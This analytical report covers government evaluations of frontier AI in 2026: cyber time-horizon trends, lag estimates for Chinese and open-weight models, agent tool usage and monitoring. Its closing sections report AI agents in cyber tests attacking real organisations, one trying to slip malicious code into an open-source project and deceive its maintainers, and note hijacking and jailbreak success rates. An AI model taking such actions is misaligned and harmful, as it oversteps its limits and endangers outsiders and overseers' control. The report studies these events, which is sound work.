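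Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would bring that to about 45 minutes by April 2026. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published around the beginning of July, puts the frontier at roughly two hours under the same compute limit. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the two figures may not come from identical fits.

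In May AISI wrote that it could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. That was the right conclusion from two models, especially since both had passed nearly all the tasks.

### What distorts the fit

AISI's longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of the tasks take eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, and testers can't estimate it without tasks that the model sometimes fails. A model that fails none of the long tasks could have a horizon of 15 hours or 150 and get much the same results.

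AISI shows this uncertainty with the bootstrap. It draws a new random sample from its own tasks and runs, estimates the horizon again, and repeats this 1,000 times to see how much the estimate varies. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper end of the resulting range was very high. But the bootstrap can't correct for tasks that AISI never wrote. If the six long tasks happen to suit AI models, every new sample will share that bias.

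The human times are also uncertain. AISI has timed people on only a few of the six longest tasks and relies mostly on experts' estimates for the others. If experts overestimate the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. If they overestimate only the long tasks, the doubling time comes out too short. For example, if the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, it has doubled three times, or once every four months. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, it has doubled only twice, or once every six months.

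AISI fits the line only to the few models that were the most capable of their time. To check whether any single model was driving the result, it left each one out in turn. The doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, one hour would grow to between 5.3 and 7.6 hours in a year. This suggests that no single model drives the result, but it doesn't test the choice of starting date or tasks.

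Even a precise fit would describe only a narrow skill. The tasks are self-contained and involve work such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking websites. Some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI models, and some that take people longer are easy. AISI also reports in its later post that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test, which a rising average can hide.

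### The computing budget

The 2.5-million-token limit probably distorts the trend more than anything else. AISI set it to test models from different years under the same conditions, and because recent models succeeded too often without it for AISI to calculate a horizon. The drawback of the limit became clearer during 2026.

In March AISI and the security company Irregular published work on how the cost of a success changes with the token budget for each attempt. With a very small budget, a model rarely succeeds, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost at first, but the cost then rises again because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or has no hope of solving the problem. For example, a model might succeed in 2% of attempts at 2.5 million tokens, 20% at 10 million and 40% at 50 million. If every attempt used its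 full budget, a success would take an average of 125 million tokens at the smallest budget, 50 million at the middle one and 125 million at the largest. A tester with limited money would choose the middle budget, even though the model would succeed half as often as at the largest.

About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the token budget reached 10 million or more, and some needed up to 50 million. On public software engineering tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On a test of mathematics and academic questions, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved it by about 22%. A larger budget made no such difference on HealthBench, a medical test, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program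 to see if it crashes.

The token budget has a large effect on time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens needed rose in proportion to the time a person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At a power of 1, a task that takes a person sixty times as long needs sixty times as many tokens, and at 0.7 it needs about 18 times as many. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on one of them may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

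AISI illustrates this relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those examples don't fit its formula, under which an hour-long task would take at most hundreds of thousands of tokens if a one-minute task took thousands. AISI says the detailed work is still to come, so it's too early to use the formula to budget for a test of week-long tasks.

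AISI fitted the trend for models from the previous year at two budgets, 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The line was about 60% steeper at the larger budget because newer models make better use of the extra tokens than older ones, so the doubling time was about five-eighths as long. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be 2.9 months at the larger one, and a one-hour horizon would grow to 17 hours in a year instead of 5.9. This example only shows the size of the effect, because AISI did not publish the 2.9-month figure and the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period.

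The horizons themselves changed even more. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at the small budget to about four hours at the large one. The frontier estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14.

The 14-hour estimate calls for some caution because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours in May. Unless AISI has added longer tasks since then, the estimate exceeds the length of any task the models attempted. AISI was able to estimate a horizon by using a "penalised" fit, which favours curves of moderate shape when the data would allow extreme ones. This is a normal technique for the problem, but it makes the estimate depend partly on the penalty. It would be safer to say that the best models could do nearly everything in the suite at 50 million tokens.

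A better set-up can improve a model's results as much as a larger token budget. According to the Trends Report, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one model. The improved agent reached a 25% success rate on practice tasks with about 13% of the tokens that a basic set-up needed. AISI used a simple set-up to measure its time horizons, which keeps the results comparable but again makes them low.

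A small, fixed token budget is reasonable for comparing models under the same conditions, although the comparison is imperfect because token prices change. But 2.5 million tokens is far too few for judging what a determined attacker could do. In AISI's hardest cyber range, a typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost less than $6, and most criminals attacking a company's network would spend more.

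### Beyond the end of the scale

That range, Zero Energy, is AISI's attempt to find something the newest models can't do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no route AISI had deliberately left open. The models had to get administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% interval of about 74–100% for the true success rate, much firmer evidence than three successes in ten on The Last Ones.

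AISI got this result after switching off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. Help Net Security reports that one standard Windows protection was also off for technical reasons, and that a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

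Zero Energy can't extend the doubling-time series because it is a single range. A score on one range can go from no successes to all successes after a large improvement, or after a modest one if the older model was already close. AISI had only two ranges in May and left them out of its time horizons for that reason. It now has more, but to measure how fast the best models are improving, it would still need many long tasks of varied difficulty and timings of people doing them. Those tasks take a long time to produce, and Zero Energy alone took five months.

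AISI had itself predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The article also quotes AISI as saying there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. That may be true, but AISI's fits could hardly supply such evidence, because they include only past test results and dates, not data on the money, chips or research ideas that might run short.

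ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* also links the doubling times to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's warning, on 30 November, about AI systems that could build their successors without human control. But AISI measured the doubling times on cyber tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit security weaknesses, so they can't show how close a model is to designing a better one. Faster progress on hacking may well accompany faster progress on AI research, since both involve a lot of programming.

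## Official estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models lag

An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone can download and run it. Its developer can't withdraw it, see how people use it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Progress at the frontier is therefore more worrying if open-weight models soon catch up. The lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. People in Washington also use the lag to judge who is winning the competition with China.

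Several bodies estimated this lag in 2025 and 2026, with results ranging from about 3 to 10 months. Most build on the same method, which matches a model to an earlier leading model with about the same score and counts the months between their release dates. For example, if a model released in June matches the best model of February, the lag is four months.

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, whereas AISI and Epoch AI compare open models with closed ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because the best open models are Chinese. But OpenAI's gpt-oss is American and open, and Alibaba has not released the weights of its larger Qwen 4.

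### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks. The announcement did not include an estimate of the lag in months.

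DeepSeek also did badly on cost, despite its low list prices. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mini achieved the same results for 35% less on average. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, V3.1 lost its price advantage once CAISI counted retries and tool calls.

The security results were worse. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the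 American models. The rates themselves are less alarming. TechRepublic reports that, on one dataset, V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, on eight benchmarks. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The scores only partly fit that description. Kimi tied with V3.1 at 40% on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%, but it was 14 points ahead of V3.1 on the other cyber test, CVE-Bench, and slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics sets. CAISI also tested for censorship in four languages. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test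 in English alone would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI did not estimate a lag in months in this evaluation either.

CAISI (2026) did give one for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. It put the lag at about eight months. The test used nine benchmarks in five domains, and these six show the pattern:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
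| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hard capture-the-flag tasks) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
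| Overall rating | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

V4 Pro did about as well as the American models in science and mathematics, but much worse on the first three tests.

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here the pupils are 35 AI models and the questions come from 16 benchmarks, some of them older. Each model i has a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

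p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales the capabilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

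CAISI converts ratings into a lag in months by plotting them against release dates and fitting a straight line through each country's leading models. The American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek did better on cost than it had in 2025. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability whose price per token wasn't much higher. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The published evaluation doesn't cover security or censorship.

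The next Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. Z.ai, another Beijing company, released it on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI did not state a lag, but the release dates imply about six months overall and four months in cyber capabilities.

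GLM-5.2's security results were mixed. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on it, but it was less resistant than American models to attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) when the task wasn't framed as malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

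### The British cyber estimate and Kimi K3

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The estimate covers only cyber-attacks and is down from the 6 to 10 months that AISI had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate rests on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second was AISI's cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. GLM-5.2 got only as far on the ranges as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

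The headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag describes GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, and doesn't really fit V4 Pro. On the cyber range The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model when it came out. V4 Pro's lag on that range was therefore more than seven months. AISI treats the upper end of the headline estimate as weaker evidence because it has only a few cyber ranges.

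AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune its set-up for them. They were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

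Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which was much less flattering. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, and because of how it hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests.

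One test was ExploitBench, in which a model gets a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 24%, and the leading American models an average of 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

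The institutes gave no lag in months, but AISI's earlier results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate. Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview, from April, averaged 22. K3's 17 steps are closest to Opus 4.6's result, which puts the lag at about five months. The lag is about three months if measured from Mythos Preview, the first closed model known to have reached 17 steps or more. A difference of one step on one simulated network changes the estimate by two months. K3 was only a few months behind by either measure, but it was very far behind the best models of July because closed models had improved so much that spring.

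### Why the figures differ

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026, it reported that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated three months. GO-Science, which tests no models itself, also gives "around 3 months" in its 2026 report, and Epoch AI is a plausible source. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report likewise took its range of 4 to 8 months from external data. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6–7 months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

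| Estimate | Models | Domain | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal | Open models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months | AISI's cyber tests |
| Frontier AI Trends Report, December 2025 | Open against closed | General | 4–8 months | External data |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Best open against best closed | General | 3 months on average | ECI |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Open against closed | General | Around 3 months | No tests of its own |
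| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months | Item response theory |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average | ECI |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains; cyber alone | About 6 months; about 4 (from release dates) | Item response theory |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months | Closed models with similar results |
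| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber | None given | ExploitBench and The Last Ones |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months | ECI for cyber |

The estimated lag probably depends most on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, five on AISI's short tasks, more than seven on AISI's main cyber range, and eight on CAISI's full set.

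Random error is small by comparison. If GPT-5 would rate about 800, as V4 Pro does, the American frontier gained 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's rating equals only about half a month of progress.

CAISI's set includes two benchmarks, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public, so developers can't easily train their models on them. V4 Pro did poorly on both. CAISI also gives each domain equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, so it may have counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. By July CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, so part of the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

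*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared trends on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. This would explain much of the difference between CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's estimate of four. The analysis also warns that private tests can overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided that problem with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own cloud servers.

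The measured lag also depends on timing. AISI measures it just after a strong open model comes out, when the lag is shortest. If no better open model appears for three months, the lag grows by about three months. Epoch AI's averages for general ability include those waiting periods.

Some of the differences are real. Open models are further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found this for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and V4 Pro's results on CAISI's benchmarks suggest the same. It is less clear whether open models are further behind in cyber than in general ability. CAISI's comparisons for GLM-5.2 imply a shorter lag in cyber, while Epoch AI's figures, which come from different months, suggest a longer one.

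The gap probably did narrow from 2025 to mid-2026, as UK AISI reported, but the narrowing may already have ended. AISI warned at the time that GLM-5.2's results didn't show whether open models would match the large improvements of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the longer lag that Epoch AI reported in October suggests that they hadn't done so quickly. By 25 November AISI had listed no newer estimate of its own.

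Other published figures give the gap as a percentage difference in performance. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. A percentage depends on the scale of the test and can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index of model performance from the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older. The best closed model scored 60, so the same data give a lag of 3.4 months or a gap of 15%.

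By late November the gap on that index was much wider. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 for the best closed model and 47 for the best Chinese one, although Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime. The article speculates that the lag could grow to nine months as Washington restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American developers try to prevent distillation (training a model on another model's output). It also presents Epoch AI's figure of 6–7 months as a gap in intelligence, although that figure covers only cyber. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation in September. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on it.

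### Whether CAISI's results serve trade policy

The Trump administration made it easy to suspect CAISI of bias. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results proved that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He also called the Chinese models "adversary AI", a phrase that the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* quoted near the top. His department is also responsible for chip export controls, and all of CAISI's public assessments since 2024 have been of Chinese models.

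Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, which explains its choice of subjects. The criticism still stands, because readers can't see how an American model would do if its security and political bias were tested as publicly.

Critics also object to the benchmarks. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a rather weak source, reports that commenters in a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News called the V4 Pro evaluation a "hit piece" because it used unpublished tests. CAISI has publicly replied that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and didn't select them by their results. It also ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out technical errors. For GLM-5.2, it used Z.ai's own instructions for mathematics problems, without which the scores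 would have been 5–10% lower.

These are good replies, though outsiders can't rerun PortBench. CAISI could publish the tasks, but then developers could train on them. CAISI has also published results that don't suit the administration, such as V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks.

The best evidence against serious bias comes from Britain's AISI, which ran its own cyber tasks on GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found it level with Opus 4.6. This supports CAISI's cyber results, but not its estimate of an eight-month lag in general ability, which is twice Epoch AI's. That estimate is defensible if private tests are the better guide, but it is best quoted alongside the lower ones.

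A small lag can support a political argument just as well as a large one. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), which argued that DeepSeek was a profound threat, opened by citing an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead at "closer to three months" than 18. Five months later, Lutnick stressed how far behind DeepSeek was, and he too wanted people to avoid Chinese AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer.

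## Observation of AI in use and of incidents

Tests show what a model can do in conditions the testers chose, but not which jobs people give to AI agents, what those agents can access, or what goes wrong over months of use. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only later, when the company was using the model internally and monitoring it.

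Governments have two main public sources of evidence about AI in use: the tools that developers publish for AI agents, and reports of incidents.

### What AI agents can reach

An AI agent can only act through its tools. Most developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one to read a calendar and another to add appointments. Many developers publish their servers, so a government can study them without any company's permission.

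AISI reported an early version of this work in its Frontier AI Trends Report, sorting over 1,000 public servers into five levels of autonomy. The much larger 2026 version, *How are AI agents used?* by Merlin Stein of AISI and Oxford, covers 177,436 tools and classifies them by what they let an agent do rather than by autonomy. Stein (2026) argues that autonomy depends on how someone sets up the agent, not on its tools. The same coding agent might ask permission before every command or run for hours without asking. This is a good reason not to treat the earlier five levels as a measure of how independently agents work.

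Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. He removed duplicates and servers that no user had starred, then used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that the rest were real servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388. The same model sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. In a bank, for instance, one tool might look up a balance, another calculate whether a customer can afford a loan, and a third send the money.

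Claude also judged whether each server gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's database, or a general one, such as a web browser. It matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. O\*NET includes workers' survey answers about how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Stein uses these answers to estimate how much is at stake when an agent does the same work.

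Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked Claude's labels for 100 tools. They agreed with 81% of the labels for perception, reasoning or action, and with 78% of those for the broad type of task. But they often disagreed with each other about the type of task, with a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.32 (0 means no more agreement than by chance, and 1 means complete agreement). Six experts agreed with 72% of Claude's labels for narrow or general access. The results for action tools are therefore the most reliable.

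Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the two main registries for this kind of software. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software development accounted for 67% of all tools and 90% of downloads. The share of new servers with clear signs that AI agents helped write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher because many developers don't label such help.

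Most action tools do medium-stakes work, such as editing files. In finance, however, the number of tools for potentially high-stakes actions is growing fast. Some send cryptocurrency, and one popular server, used mainly in Cyprus, executes trades. An agent that misreads an instruction could lose a customer's money in seconds, with no way to get it back. Stein also discusses "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw deposits at the same time, but says such systemic risks are mostly theoretical so far. AISI tried the method in a monitoring project with Britain's financial authorities. A financial regulator could use the method to spot a new kind of trading tool early, but not to find out how much money agents had moved with the tool.

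Public data leave out a lot. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and downloads count installations rather than uses. An automated system that installs a server on a fresh machine every night adds about 30 downloads a month, while an office worker who uses a connector built into a chatbot a hundred times adds none. Tools that a bank builds for its own staff don't appear in the data.

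The figures also overstate the importance of programming. Computing and mathematical work makes up 92% of downloads in Stein's data, but 52% of use of Anthropic's API and 30% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. The geographical figures are even less reliable. About half of the downloads come from the United States, but the location data cover only PyPI, and the paper gives China's share as about 5% in one place and 11% in another.

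Public tools can still give early warning. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. However, Stein's method would need many more such examples before a regulator could rely on it.

### Monitoring systems after release

CAISI asked what the people who run AI systems would need in order to monitor them properly. It held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and following references until it had 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and CAISI did the same with passages from the papers.

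Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published the results as NIST AI 800-4. They divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What it checks | An example of what is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Noticing gradual changes in performance |
| Operation | Whether the service is reliable | Keeping logs across many machines |
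| Human factors | Whether people can understand the system and get good results | Seeing how people and the AI change each other's behaviour |
| Security | Whether it resists attack and misuse | Identifying deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Whether it follows the rules | Keeping track of complex policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people | Deciding how to measure benefits |

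Some problems affect all six categories. Companies share too little information about their data, model components and incidents. Organisations struggle to hire people who can do the monitoring. Experts haven't settled how often to monitor, how much work to put on users, or how much of the checking to automate. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring.

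NIST AI 800-4 is useful as a list of problems, but it mostly reports what experts think and doesn't measure how common they are. It leaves out adoption and wider economic trends, so it would not cover a study like Stein's, although he reviewed a draft. The workshops took place more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026, and four of the eight authors had left NIST by the time the document came out in March 2026. CAISI had identified incident monitoring as a gap but hadn't yet said how to fill it.

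### The incident in AISI's own tests

AISI itself caused one of the clearest incidents. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI stopped the test and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but some of the activity had begun three days earlier. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

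AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is available only to selected partners, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers. One of the maintainers spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

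The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. As usual in its cyber tests, AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the developers' filters, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the test in some runs with correct instructions. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

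In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to test whether Mythos 5 simply thought that everything was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall when AISI edited the model's summary of its earlier work to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

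These results make an honest misunderstanding much less plausible. They don't rule it out, because the targets in the new experiments were simulated, and the model might have detected that without being able to explain how. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, since the model reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. The researchers also found similar problems in other companies' models, though these were less pronounced than in Mythos 5.

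AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its work. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, AISI had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed how it designs them. The new controls may make its later cyber scores harder to compare with its earlier ones, because agents had previously downloaded tools for their tasks from the open internet. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

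### How governments learned of incidents at AI companies

AISI could report its own incident within a week. To learn of incidents inside companies, governments seem to have depended mainly on the companies or the victims coming forward. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI disclosed undesired behaviour by AI agents within a few months. There is no public sign that a monitoring unit detected any of these cases first.

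In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so for about a week it could not have told a government what had happened.

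Anthropic took longer, disclosing three breaches on 30 July from tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It later disclosed a fourth. Anthropic says all four happened in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The company then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. That search is much larger than any a monitoring unit has described, but its reliability depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other versions of itself.

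These dates show when the public learned of the incidents. The companies may have told officials privately before then, so the delays are the longest that governments could have faced. Even so, about three months is long for a unit meant to warn ministers, since developers released several new models in that time.

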